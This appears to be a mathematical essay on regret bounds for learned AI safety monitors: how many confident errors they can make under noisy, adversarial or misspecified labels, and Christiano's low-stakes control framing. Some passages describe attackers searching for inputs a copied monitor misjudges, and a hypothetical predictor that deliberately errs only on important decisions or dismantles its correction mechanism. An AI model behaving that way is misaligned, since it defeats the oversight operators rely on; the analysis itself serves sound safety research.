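| Level ε | Least cost of an error, nats | A million rules (13.8 nats) | Regret bound of the running example (622 nats) | Margin 0.01, d = 100 (529 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 19 | 897 | 763 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 3 | 135 | 114 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1 | 45 | 38 |

The theorem's weakness is its dependence on the margin, which nobody knows in advance and which a single new input close to the boundary can shrink. With Bradley-Terry comparisons, one near-tie among a million pairs is enough to shrink it. A tenfold smaller margin adds 228 nats to the bound, which allows about 50 more confident errors, so any one near-tie has a limited effect. But near-ties become more likely the longer the sequence runs. Di Gennaro and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are normally distributed and the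 weights are so large that, with high probability, every label follows the rule. The margin they can guarantee is then inversely proportional to T, so the bound still grows with d ln T. At 95 per cent confidence, with 100 features and a million rounds, its leading term is about 2,185 nats, which allows 474 confident errors.

No algorithm can remove the dependence on the margin entirely. Foster and colleagues show that if $B$ is large enough, every learner has regret of order $d\ln\big(B/(\sqrt d\,\ln T)\big)$ on some sequence. Their sequences are separable with margin $\gamma = \ln(T)/B$, so the lower bound is of order $d\ln\big(1/(\gamma\sqrt d)\big)$.

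### The solid-angle vote

As ν grows, the mixture gives more credence to very long weight vectors. These assign probabilities near 0 or 1 to almost every action, so a vector that got even one past label wrong loses practically all its credence. That leaves only the directions that classify every past example correctly. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that the mixture's probability for "unsafe" converges to the fraction of these remaining directions that would classify the new action as unsafe. They call this a solid-angle vote because, in three dimensions, the remaining directions fill a solid angle, and each part of it counts in proportion to its size.

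With two features, the directions form a circle. Suppose the labels so far have ruled out all but a 150-degree arc, and only the directions in its last 1.2 degrees classify the next action as unsafe. The monitor gives "unsafe" a probability of 1.2/150, or 0.008. If the reviewer then labels the action unsafe, the loss is 4.8 nats and the arc shrinks to 1.2 degrees.

Each confident error at level 0.01 removes at least 99 per cent of the surviving directions in this way. But a margin of 0.01 guarantees that everything within 0.57 degrees of the correct direction survives for good, which in the plane is an arc of 1.15 degrees. Starting from 360 degrees, there is room for one reduction by a factor of 100 and not for two. In 100 dimensions the protected cap is only about 10⁻¹⁹⁹ of all directions, so there is room for 99. (The theorem's figure of 114 is higher because its proof has to cover finite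 ν.)

The vote resembles a support vector machine, a classifier that picks the separating direction with the widest margin. Di Gennaro and colleagues show that among the weight vectors that meet a fixed minimum score on every past example, the most probable one points in the direction that the support vector machine picks. The support vector machine uses only that direction, while the vote also reflects how many of the other directions would give a different label.

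In the limit, the vote gives a label probability zero if no surviving direction predicts it. This is harmless as long as the labels follow a linear rule, but one mislabelled example can eliminate every direction and make the loss infinite.

### The limit can be reached

The counting bound assumes the worst case, in which the learner uses its whole loss budget on confident errors. A simple example shows that this can happen.

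Suppose an agent can take k kinds of action that the monitor has never seen. Each kind is either always safe or always unsafe, and a rule is a list of the unsafe kinds. The designers consider danger rare, so their prior makes each kind unsafe with a small probability ε, independently of the others. In fact, all k kinds are unsafe. When the first kind appears, the mixture gives "unsafe" a probability of ε and makes a confident error. After seeing the label, it never misjudges that kind again, but its probability for each of the other kinds stays at ε because the prior treats them as independent. It therefore makes one confident error on each kind, for a total of k.

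The prior probability of the correct rule is $\varepsilon^k$, so the regret bound is $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and the counting bound allows exactly $k$ errors. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a regret bound of 622 nats allows 135 dangers to be missed one after another. The other 999,865 rounds can all repeat known kinds and add no loss.

The prior in this example is reasonable. If 135 of the 13,500 new kinds are unsafe, a mixture with this prior loses about 756 nats on the first appearances of all 13,500. A more cautious prior that gives every new kind a probability of 0.5 makes no confident errors but loses 9,357 nats. The 135 errors are the number expected when each of 13,500 kinds has a one per cent chance of being unsafe. A monitor could avoid them only by using features that the dangerous kinds share, so that it could learn from the first few to recognise the rest.

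Linear rules do have shared features, but an adversary can exploit the solid-angle vote in a similar way. After some labels have been revealed, the adversary can choose an input that only one per cent of the surviving directions classify as unsafe, and label it unsafe. The adversary can repeat this as long as a direction with the required margin survives.

### Keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1

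There is a cheap way to make confident errors impossible, which is to stop the model from being confident. Foster and colleagues replace each probability p with

$$p' = (1-\mu)\,p + \frac{\mu}{2},$$

so no label ever gets less than μ/2. This is a smooth form of clipping. They bound the extra loss at 2μ a round. With two labels the exact maximum is −ln(1 − μ/2), or roughly μ/2, which the learner pays when it was certain and right.

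Di Gennaro and colleagues use the same step with a tiny μ in their sampling method, shifting predictions slightly towards 0.5. This adds at most a quarter of a nat to the total loss over a million rounds, and it prevents an infinite loss when the learner's approximation of the mixture assigns probability zero to the observed label.

Ruling out confident errors at level 0.01 requires a much larger μ. With μ = 0.022, every label gets a probability of at least 0.011, so no such errors occur on any sequence. This can add as much as 0.011 nats of loss per round, or about 11,000 nats over a million rounds, which is 18 times the regret bound of 622. With a floor of one in a thousand, the maximum would be about 1,000 nats, and with a floor of one in 100,000, about 10.

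The errors remain after clipping. A monitor that would have given the deletion of the only backup a 0.0001 probability of being unsafe now gives it 0.011, and the agent still deletes the directory. Clipping also preserves the order of the probabilities, so for any blocking threshold on the original monitor, there is a threshold at which the clipped monitor blocks exactly the same actions. However, the operator can no longer distinguish actions with a one per cent risk from actions with almost none. If the operator reviews every action with at least a one per cent chance of being unsafe, the clipped monitor sends every action to review.

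A monitor that always answers 0.5 makes no confident errors, so a count of zero is informative only together with evidence that the monitor is often confident and right. When the labels follow a fixed rule, a small total loss provides that evidence. For example, if the total loss over a million rounds is 529 nats, the monitor gave the correct label a probability above 0.99 in all but at most about 53,000 rounds.

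### Older versions of the argument

The same argument appears in theories of online learning that count mistakes rather than measure log loss. Nick Littlestone's work in the 1980s made mistake bounds a standard measure. Wu and colleagues use two predictors to explain the basic case, in which the class of rules is finite and one rule is always right.

The consistent predictor picks any rule that fits all past labels and uses it to predict the next one. Each mistake eliminates at least one rule, and in the worst case only one. For example, the class might contain the rule "everything is safe" and, for each of 999,999 actions, a rule that only that action is unsafe. If everything is in fact safe, the predictor may judge each action by the one rule that labels it unsafe. It can then make 999,999 mistakes, all of which are confident errors if it predicts with certainty.

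The halving predictor takes a majority vote among the rules that still fit the labels. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so a million rules allow at most 19 mistakes. The counting bound at ε = 0.5 gives the same limit, because the majority is wrong only when a mixture with equal credences gave the true label a probability of one half or less, and 13.8 nats divided by ln 2, rounded down, is 19. The log-loss bound also limits how many of these mistakes can be confident. A learner that makes three errors at level 0.01 has used up its 13.8 nats and can't make any of the other 16 mistakes.

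For linear rules with a margin, Foster and colleagues derive a mistake bound of order $d\ln(\ln(T)/\gamma)$ from their mixture, and mention that a version of the ellipsoid method, a classical optimisation algorithm, is known to achieve a bound of this type. The perceptron algorithm makes at most 1/γ² mistakes, whatever the number of features. At a margin of 0.01 that is 10,000, far more than the 763 for the mixture with 100 features. With 4,096 features, the mixture's leading term alone allows about 31,000 mistakes, so the perceptron has the better guarantee. But the perceptron does not output probabilities, so its bound counts near misses and confident errors alike.

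Ray Solomonoff's theory of universal induction uses a more ambitious class, which contains every computable process that could generate the data. The prior credence of a process is about $2^{-K}$, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts Solomonoff's central result that the total squared distance between this mixture's predictions and predictions made with knowledge of the true process is bounded in terms of the true process's K. For deterministic processes, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the number of prediction errors as on the order of the sequence's complexity.

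*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound by Marcus Hutter that is directly comparable to the counting bound. If the process is deterministic and has prior credence w, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong observations sum to at most ln(1/w) over all rounds. With the universal prior, this limit is K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. Hutter's bound is weaker than the log-loss bound because a confident error at level 0.01 adds only about 1 to the sum of wrong probabilities but 4.6 to the log loss. For a rule with a prior credence of one in a million, the sum allows 13 such errors and the log loss allows 3. For a safety policy that takes 1,000 bits to write as a program, the log-loss bound allows 150 over an unlimited number of rounds. No computer can run the universal mixture exactly, so this figure is a theoretical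 benchmark.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* explains the strong bound for Solomonoff prediction in the same way as the bound for the halving predictor, because every error at least halves the mixture's probability for the sequence. This argument fails for an agent that also chooses actions. The paper conjectures that a bound proportional to K holds for such an agent, but it can show only that each error eliminates at least one program, which gives a bound of order $2^K$. The gap between these two bounds is the same as the gap between the bounds for the halving and consistent predictors.

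All these counts assume the exact mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies learners that only approximate it, with neural networks as the intended case. These networks are trained to minimise log loss on sequences from many sources, then adapt to a new source through their context while their weights stay fixed. If the network's expected log loss, averaged over sources drawn from the prior, exceeds the mixture's by at most η, its total error on a source with prior credence w is at most of order ln(1/w) + η/w. When w is small, η/w can be far larger than ln(1/w).

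Li and Teng show that the second term is unavoidable by constructing a predictor that matches the mixture except after one rare history, where it assigns probability 0.5 for a while. A small change to their construction produces confident errors. In the example with a million rules, suppose the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 for N rounds, but only after a history that identifies one particular rule. That history has probability one in a million under the mixture, so each of these rounds adds at most 0.0000046 nats to the expected loss. A limit of η = 0.001 nats over the entire sequence therefore allows 217 such rounds. If that rule is the correct one, the predictor makes 217 confident errors, while the exact mixture could make at most 3. Averaged over rules drawn from the prior, the excess error stays of order η, so the difference would hardly show on a benchmark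 that samples its test cases in the same proportions as the training data.

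## How many confident errors are possible when the labels are noisy?

Human reviewers misread log files, click the wrong button and judge the same borderline action differently on different days. Suppose they follow some rule in the monitor's class but flip one label in ten at random. The best fixed model then assigns probability 0.9 to the rule's label and 0.1 to the other. It loses −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats, per round on average, and about 325,000 nats over a million rounds.

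Adding the 622 nats of regret to the best model's loss and dividing by 4.6 nats, the minimum loss from a confident error at level 0.01, gives a limit of about 70,700 such errors. The best model makes none, since it never assigns a label a probability below 0.1. Regret is 0.2 per cent of the total loss. The rest comes from noise that no model could have predicted, but the counting bound treats all of it as loss that could have come from confident errors.

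When labels are noisy, a monitor can make confident errors even if its probabilities are correct. Suppose 1 per cent of actions of some kind are unsafe, and the monitor gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.01 each time. It makes a confident error at level 0.01 whenever one of these actions is unsafe, or about 10,000 times in a million rounds. A probability that is far off is more worrying, such as 0.01 for an action that reviewers would label unsafe at least half the time. Below, a "misjudged round" is one where the monitor's probability is far off in this way, whichever label the reviewer gives.

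### Noise cancels out of the comparison

Labels are well-specified if some fixed model $w^*$ in the class states the true probability of label 1 in every round. Write $p_t^*$ for that true probability and $p_t$ for the learner's. Both models pay for the noise, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Given the input and everything that happened before, the expected difference is

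$$\mathbb E_{t-1}\big[\ell(p_t,y_t)-\ell(p_t^*,y_t)\big] = p_t^*\ln\frac{p_t^*}{p_t}+(1-p_t^*)\ln\frac{1-p_t^*}{1-p_t}.$$

The right-hand side is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, from the mixture's regret bound. It is zero when the true and stated probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

Summing over the rounds gives the learner's expected excess loss over $w^*$. The comparator, being the best model in hindsight, loses no more than $w^*$ does, so this excess is at most the regret:

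$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{KL}(p_t^*\|p_t)\Big]\le \mathbb E[R_T].$$

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph, calls this inequality folklore.

If the monitor assigns a probability of 1 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln 50 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or 1.61 nats. The divergence is larger if the true probability is higher or the monitor's is lower. A regret of 622 nats therefore allows at most 385 rounds with errors at least this large in expectation, or one round in 2,600.

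With fixed-rule labels, the same regret allowed only 135 confident errors. The number is higher here because each noisy label provides less evidence. Half the time the reviewer says "safe" and the monitor loses 0.68 nats less than the true model, and the other half it loses 3.9 nats more. For a mixture over a million models with equal starting credences, the limit rises from three confident errors to eight misjudged rounds in expectation.

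The inequality also limits confident errors in the original sense, where only the observed label matters. In the worst case, the monitor assigns one label a probability of 1 per cent in every round, while that label's true probability is always 1.37 per cent. This adds 0.00062 nats a round and uses up the 622 nats over the million rounds. The expected number of confident errors at level 0.01 is 13,700, compared with 10,000 if the true probability were 1 per cent.

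### From an average to a near-certainty

An operator runs the monitor only once, so a bound on the average over many hypothetical runs gives limited assurance. Given the expected total of 622 nats, Markov's inequality implies a bound of 622,000 nats, or 385,000 misjudged rounds, that holds with probability 99.9 per cent. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a standard tool for sums of bounded random terms, gives a tighter bound. But even if no loss exceeded 10 nats, it would add about 78,000 nats to the regret and allow nearly 49,000 misjudged rounds.

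A method designed for log loss adds only 13.8 nats. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the learner gave to the label that occurred, divided by the probability that the true model gave to it. Now define

$$M_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{\sqrt{r_s}}{\mathbb E_{s-1}[\sqrt{r_s}]},\qquad M_0=1.$$

Each factor has an expected value of 1, whatever happened before. $M_t$ is therefore a nonnegative martingale, which behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one coin, never goes into debt and plays only fair games. (In a supermartingale, which the theorem also covers, the games may be unfavourable to the gambler.) By Ville's inequality, the probability that the fortune ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. For example, the gambler has at most one chance in a thousand of ever holding more than a thousand coins.

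The expected value in the denominator has a simple form:

$$\mathbb E_{t-1}[\sqrt{r_t}]=\sqrt{p_t^*p_t}+\sqrt{(1-p_t^*)(1-p_t)}=1-\tfrac12 H_t^2,$$

$$H_t^2=\big(\sqrt{p_t^*}-\sqrt{p_t}\big)^2+\big(\sqrt{1-p_t^*}-\sqrt{1-p_t}\big)^2.$$

$H_t^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the true and the stated probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of $M_T$ is at most ln(1/δ), which means that

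$$-\sum_{t=1}^T\ln\big(1-\tfrac12H_t^2\big)\le -\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^T\ln r_t+\ln\frac1\delta .$$

The sum of the terms −ln $r_t$ is the learner's excess loss over the true model, which is at most the regret. Since −ln(1 − x) is at least x, doubling both sides gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T H_t^2\le R_T+2\ln\frac1\delta .$$

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) includes this inequality, with the same constants, as a lemma in a theory of how agents learn to make decisions. Using a power of the likelihood ratio is an older idea, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* traces to Wong and Shen, van de Geer, and Zhang. That monograph describes it as remarkable that the added term doesn't grow with T, even though log loss can be unbounded.

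The constants depend on how the distance is defined. For example, *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared Hellinger distance. With that definition, the lemma's right-hand side must also be halved, and leaving it unchanged would double every count.

When the monitor states a probability of 1 per cent and the true probability is 50 per cent, $H_t^2$ is 0.451. With δ = 0.001, the budget is 622 + 13.8 nats, so with probability 99.9 per cent the monitor misjudges at most 1,408 rounds in this way. The table below gives the limits for other misjudgments, with larger numbers rounded.

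| The monitor says | The truth is | Limit in expectation | Limit with probability 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 2% or more | 159,000 | 365,000 |
| 1% or less | 10% or more | 4,300 | 13,000 |
| 1% or less | 50% or more | 385 | 1,408 |
| 1% or less | 90% or more | 162 | 538 |
| 1% or less | 100% | 135 | 353 |
| 0.0001% or less | 50% or more | 100 | 1,088 |

The top row matters if unsafe actions are rare and the operator uses the stated probabilities to decide how many reviewers to hire. The monitor may understate the risk by half in 159,000 rounds, nearly a sixth of the total. The bottom row shows a weakness of the Hellinger version. The distance can't exceed 2, so the limit hardly falls when the monitor's stated probability is one in a million instead of one in a hundred. The KL divergence has no ceiling, so the limit in expectation falls from 385 to 100.

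Part of the gap between 385 and 1,408 comes from using the square root of $r_t$. The same proof works for any power of $r_t$ between 0 and 1 that is fixed in advance. Smaller powers give a distance closer to the KL divergence but increase the term with ln(1/δ). For misjudged rounds at these two levels, a power of 0.07 is close to the best choice and reduces the limit from 1,408 to 503.

Ville's inequality covers all rounds at once, so the operator may check the bound at any time without weakening it. The operator can also use the monitor's actual regret, which can be computed by fitting the best fixed model to the labels so far. If that regret were 200 nats instead of 622, the limit on confident errors would fall from 1,408 to 473.

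### The inputs may still come from an adversary

Neither proof restricts the inputs. In the lemma of Foster, Kakade and colleagues, each input may depend on the whole past, and only the label has to follow the true model. *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, by Foster and Krishnamurthy, likewise lets an adaptive adversary choose the situations that a decision-maker faces. An attacker who has copied the monitor's weights can therefore search for the action on which the monitor is most wrong and submit it. In expectation, the attacker can do this 385 times if the monitor assigns a probability of 1 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent, and each success yields a label that helps to correct the monitor.

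The proofs assume that the attacker cannot influence the label noise. They fail if the attacker knows which cases will go to a careless reviewer and submits the worst actions then, because the probability of the label "unsafe" would differ from the one $w^*$ assigns to that input. If the attacker instead makes dangerous actions look harmless to every reviewer, the labels may still follow a model in the class. In that case the bound holds, but it concerns the probability that a reviewer says "unsafe", not the probability of harm.

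Foster and Krishnamurthy allow the labels to be any numbers between 0 and 1, as long as their means match a model in the class. This is an even weaker assumption than treating each label as a coin toss with the right bias. For a safety monitor, the label could be the share of a panel of five reviewers who call an action unsafe. The derivation of the KL bound still holds because the log loss is linear in the label. The reviewers may even influence one another, as long as the expected share matches the model.

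### Errors measured against the rule behind the labels

If reviewers follow a definite policy and merely slip now and then, the operator cares about the policy's verdict more than about the reviewer's next click. Wu and colleagues recount a striking result for this case by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz. One of N rules is correct, and an adversary chooses the inputs. The reviewer flips the correct label with a probability that may vary from round to round but never exceeds η. Some learner then predicts the correct label with an expected number of mistakes of at most

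$$\frac{\ln N}{1-2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}} .$$

For a million rules and η = 0.1, the limit is 34 mistakes over any number of rounds, even though a million rounds could contain 100,000 wrong labels. With η = 0.4, the limit rises to about 680 because the additional wrong labels make the correct rule much harder to identify.

Wu and colleagues obtain a similar bound from log loss. Their learner turns each rule into a model that gives the prescribed label a probability of 0.9, then mixes these models as before. If the reviewer errs less than one time in ten, the correct rule's model overstates the noise, so the labels are no longer well-specified. The proof shows that this does no harm, because the learner's expected loss in every round is still at least as high as that of the correct rule's model. The learner therefore can't offset larger losses in some rounds by doing better than that model in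 others. A related inequality gives the high-probability version, and *Robust Online Classification* (2023) describes it as the key to reducing this misspecified problem to the well-specified one.

The argument also limits the number of confident errors about the rule. Suppose the correct rule classifies an action as unsafe, but the rules that do so have a total credence of at most 1 per cent. The mixture then gives the label "unsafe" a probability of at most 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, while the correct rule's model gives it 0.9. The expected excess loss in that round is at least 1.69 nats, so a budget of 13.8 nats allows eight such rounds in expectation, compared with three without noise.

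These bounds require the reviewer to be clearly more accurate than chance in every round, which may not hold for borderline actions. Wu and colleagues also study a case in which the reviewer may come arbitrarily close to guessing, but only rarely. If the share of rounds in which the reviewer's accuracy is below 50 per cent plus r shrinks in proportion to r, the number of mistakes over T rounds can grow as fast as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, that is on the order of 10,000 mistakes. The worst-case lower bound is of the same order.

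### When no model in the class describes the labels

In the well-specified case, the learner is unlikely to beat the true model by much. The ratio $r_t$ has an expected value of at most 1 even without the square root, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the learner is ever more than 6.9 nats ahead is at most one in a thousand. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a survey of a statistical method that selects models by how well they compress data, calls this property "no-hypercompression". It prevents a learner from offsetting its losses on misjudged rounds with gains on other rounds.

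The property fails if no model in the class states the true probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove a general bound in which the labels may follow any distribution at all. For log loss and any fixed model w in the class, it amounts to

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{KL}(p_t^*\|p_t)\Big]\le \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^*\|p_w(x_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb E[R_T].$$

The new term is the misfit of w, meaning how far its probabilities are from the true ones. Noise still cancels, so the limit is much tighter than the simple count as long as the misfit is small. But the bound allows more confident errors as the misfit of the best fixed model grows, and it allows them in any round.

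Cyclic preferences can make the misfit of the best Bradley-Terry model large, because no Bradley-Terry model can represent a cycle. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability 0.9 each, and the three comparisons are equally frequent, the misfit is 0.368 nats per comparison. If such cycles supply 100,000 of the million comparisons, the total is 36,800 nats. A learner that can represent the cycles may predict these probabilities correctly, which makes its expected loss on these comparisons 36,800 nats lower than that of the best Bradley-Terry model. It can then be badly wrong on some of the other 900,000 comparisons, which a Bradley-Terry model may describe perfectly, and still meet its regret bound. The limit on the number of rounds in which it predicts 1 per cent when the true probability is at least 50 per cent rises from 385 to about 23,200.

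Disagreement between raters has a similar effect only if it is systematic. Suppose one group of reviewers labels server restarts unsafe 95 per cent of the time and another group 5 per cent of the time. If the groups are of equal size and the operator assigns reviewers at random, the true probability is 50 per cent, and a model in the class can predict that. If one group works by day and the other by night, the true probability switches between 95 and 5 per cent. When the two shifts see equally many restarts, a fixed model that doesn't take the time as an input can do no better than predict 50 per cent, and its misfit is 0.49 nats per restart. A learner that follows recent labels closely can beat it. Over 10,000 restarts, the possible gain is about 4,900 nats, enough to offset about 3,060 misjudged rounds on other actions.

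A Bayesian mixture can produce such an offset without being designed to. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) simulates a regression problem in which the models are wrong about the noise and some data points are very easy to predict. For about the first 100 observations, the mixture had a lower total log loss than the best single model, mainly because it did much better on the easy points, where no improvement was needed. This is a mild version of the problem, since the mixture was only sometimes worse on the other points, and only by a little, and its overall lead was temporary.

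The effect doesn't always disappear with more data, either. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a simple logistic regression model and a data distribution for which the mixture's credences never converge on the best model, even though that model has a substantial prior credence. The mixture's regret bound still holds in this example, so a low regret doesn't show that the learner has found the best model, or that it agrees with that model on any particular kind of input.

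The size of the regret doesn't indicate the misfit either. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (2021) compares the best achievable regret with and without the assumption that the class contains the true distribution. For Gaussian distributions with an unknown mean, the two coincide in the limit of many rounds. An operator who sees a regret of 622 nats can't tell whether the bound on misjudged rounds is 385 or many thousands.

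The operator can shrink the misfit by enlarging the class. Adding the reviewer's shift as a feature solves the problem with the restarts. For cycles, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a general preference model that assigns a probability directly to each pair of responses and includes Bradley-Terry as a special case. The paper still assumes that the true preference probabilities belong to the class, but cycles no longer violate that assumption.

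A linear version of this idea keeps the 100 feature differences and adds the feature $\varphi_i(a)\varphi_j(b)-\varphi_j(a)\varphi_i(b)$ for every pair i < j, for a total of 5,050 features. Each added feature changes sign when the two responses are swapped. With B = 10, inputs of length at most 1 and the best prior variance, the mixture's regret bound rises from 441 to about 3,960 nats. If the enlarged class fits the cyclic comparisons perfectly, the change lowers the total budget once more than about 9,600 of the million comparisons come from cycles like the one above. Below that number, the higher regret bound adds more misjudged rounds to the budget than the better fit removes.

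## Can a model with low regret be wrong when it matters most?

If no model in the comparator class assigns the true probabilities, a learner can beat all of them in some rounds and do worse in others. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano imagines a predictor, Predict, whose bad rounds are the important ones. Overall, it does at least as well as any strategy a human could carry out, and it is far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. Each time Predict gets this detail right, it gains a point over its human comparators. Whenever its operators rely on it for an important decision, it answers completely wrongly and loses a point. If there are more trivial details than important decisions, Predict can get every important decision wrong and still satisfy its guarantee.

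Under log loss, very small gains over many rounds can offset confident errors. Suppose the server agent reads a harmless file in 100,000 of the million rounds. In those rounds, the best fixed model gives "safe" a probability of 0.99, and the monitor gives it nearly 1. The monitor's loss is then about 0.01 nats lower per round, or 1,000 nats lower in total. This offsets 217 confident errors at level 0.01, even if the best fixed model loses almost nothing in those 217 rounds. An operator who measured the monitor's regret would find it close to zero. The 622 nats of regret that the bound permits would allow another 135 errors.

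Christiano calls this behaviour very unnatural and does not expect a real system to do it deliberately, but he points out that the guarantee doesn't exclude it. A Bayesian mixture doesn't keep such a score, but its gains and losses can still fall on different inputs by accident, as with the reviewers who judged server restarts differently by day and by night. When dangers are rare, a monitor can miss all of them even with no surplus.

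### A monitor that misses every danger

Suppose 100 of a million actions are unsafe, and a monitor assigns every action a 0.0001 probability of being unsafe. Its log loss is 9.21 nats on each unsafe action and 0.0001 on each safe one, for a total of 921 + 100 = 1,021 nats, or about 0.001 per action. The probability it assigns equals the true share of unsafe actions, and it classifies 99.99 per cent of actions correctly, but it misses every unsafe one.

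With d = 200, B = 10 and a prior variance of 100, the sharper form of Kakade and Ng's bound is about 1,174 nats. The constant monitor's loss is within that bound even if some weight vector in the class identifies all 100 unsafe actions. A mixture would usually learn from the first few unsafe actions and do better than the constant monitor, but an operator who knows only the bound cannot rule out a monitor that never learns to recognise unsafe actions.

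Even under a tighter bound, a monitor can miss every unsafe action. With a prior variance of 0.5, the bound falls to 744 nats, and the constant monitor violates it if the best fixed model loses only 45 nats. However, a monitor that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.01 for the 100 unsafe actions and 0.00005 for all the others loses about 510 nats. It satisfies the bound and still misses all 100 at level 0.01.

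The total log loss also gives a developer little help in choosing between monitors. If noisy labels on other judgments add 50,000 nats, even perfect detection of the 100 dangers lowers the total by only about 2 per cent. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in algorithmic fairness, where a model with good overall accuracy can perform badly on particular groups of people.

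### Low stakes and high stakes

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* is a guide to Paul Christiano's research programme that he endorses as a reasonable representation of his views. In the comments, a reader asked him whether developers could train a system until it had made nearly all the errors its regret bound allowed, so that it could make few more after deployment, whatever inputs it received. Christiano called this "extremely infeasible" because developers would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake by training on inputs designed to make the system fail.

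The reader replied that a system 1,000 errors short of its bound could then answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly. Christiano agreed.

The unused regret of a Bayesian mixture can be calculated. Suppose a million rules start with equal credence and one of them is always right. After 900,000 routine actions, 1,000 rules still fit every label, so each has a credence of 0.001. The mixture has lost 6.9 nats and can lose at most another 6.9, enough for one more confident error at level 0.01. More routine actions don't reduce the unused regret, because the remaining rules agree on them. To use it up before deployment, developers would have to find the inputs on which the rules disagree.

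Christiano planned to have the system repeatedly test another model for dangerous behaviour, so 1,000 wrong answers in a row did not worry him. If the system fails 10 per cent of the time, the other 90 per cent of the tests can still find the problem. Even after 1,000 failures, test number 1,001 can succeed, and he expected 1,001 tests to be a tiny fraction of the training.

The reader worried that after deployment, a change in the inputs could at any time trigger the errors that the regret bound still allowed, and that people might give feedback far too slowly for fast AI systems. Developers would then have to choose between falling behind their competitors and continuing without enough oversight. Christiano agreed that the errors could come later, but said this is true of any machine-learning system. He was relatively optimistic that developers could reduce the human's part to answering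 very simple questions, on which a learned model would stay reliable even for unfamiliar inputs.

Christiano's argument depends on being able to repeat a failed test without harm, which an agent cannot do if, for example, it has deleted the only backup. Christiano makes this distinction explicit in later work on AI alignment, calling a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such situations, only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

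He also gives a formal version, in which the goal is for total utility over T rounds to be within order ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve. Here ρ is the largest difference that a single decision can make to expected utility, assuming good decisions afterwards, and k is the delay, in rounds, before the system can learn from a decision. Ignoring constants, the allowed shortfall over a million rounds with a delay of one round is 1,000ρ, which equals the harm from 1,000 of the worst possible decisions. With a delay of 100 rounds, it is 100,000ρ, or a tenth of the harm from making the worst decision every time.

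A thousand such errors in a million actions may be acceptable if ρ is the harm from restarting a test server, but one may be too many if ρ is the harm from losing a company's only backup. A high-stakes error can also prevent the system from learning, as in Christiano's example of a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. The online protocol doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a label and another round always follow.

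For errors of this kind, Christiano hopes to train models that never fail irrecoverably, even in the laboratory, by having them stay well away from anything potentially catastrophic. One critic objected that splitting a large task into small decisions doesn't make the task low-stakes, because a system may make the same mistake in all of them. Christiano also acknowledges that low stakes don't guarantee safety, since a situation can deteriorate through many small steps that people don't understand.

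### Giving unsafe cases more weight

An operator who cares more about missed dangers than false alarms can multiply the log loss by W whenever the label is "unsafe", but this raises the regret bound from ln N to W ln N. Both bounds follow from a general theorem in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009). If a loss function is η-mixable, a learner can guarantee a regret of at most (ln N)/η against N models. Let x and y be a model's losses for the two possible labels. The loss function is η-mixable if the set of points $(e^{-\eta x}, e^{-\eta y})$ is convex once it includes all pairs of larger losses. Ordinary log loss meets this condition with η = 1, while the weighted version meets it only up to η = 1/W.

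With a million rules and W = 100, the bound is 1,382 weighted nats. A missed unsafe case at level 0.01 adds at least 460 weighted nats of loss, so when one rule is always right, the limit on missed unsafe cases is still three, because the weighting multiplies both the loss from each miss and the bound by 100. A confident false alarm still adds only 4.6, so the same bound allows 300 of them.

Weighting does limit how much gains on safe actions can offset missed unsafe ones. The monitor's 1,000-nat gain from harmless file reads now offsets only two missed unsafe cases instead of 217.

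For logistic models, the derivation of the 622-nat bound still works when each safe round counts one hundredth as much as an unsafe one. A million rounds with 100 unsafe actions are then equivalent to about 10,100 unsafe rounds, and the bound is 100 × 392 = 39,200 weighted nats. Leaving out the comparator loss, this lowers the limit on missed unsafe cases at level 0.01 from 135 to 85.

In the example with 200 features, the weighted bound is about 71,500. A monitor that always outputs 0.0001 has a weighted loss of 92,200, so the theorem now excludes it if the best fixed model is nearly perfect. But a monitor that always outputs 0.0099 has a weighted loss of 56,100, which is within the bound, and it still misses all 100 dangers at a threshold of 0.01.

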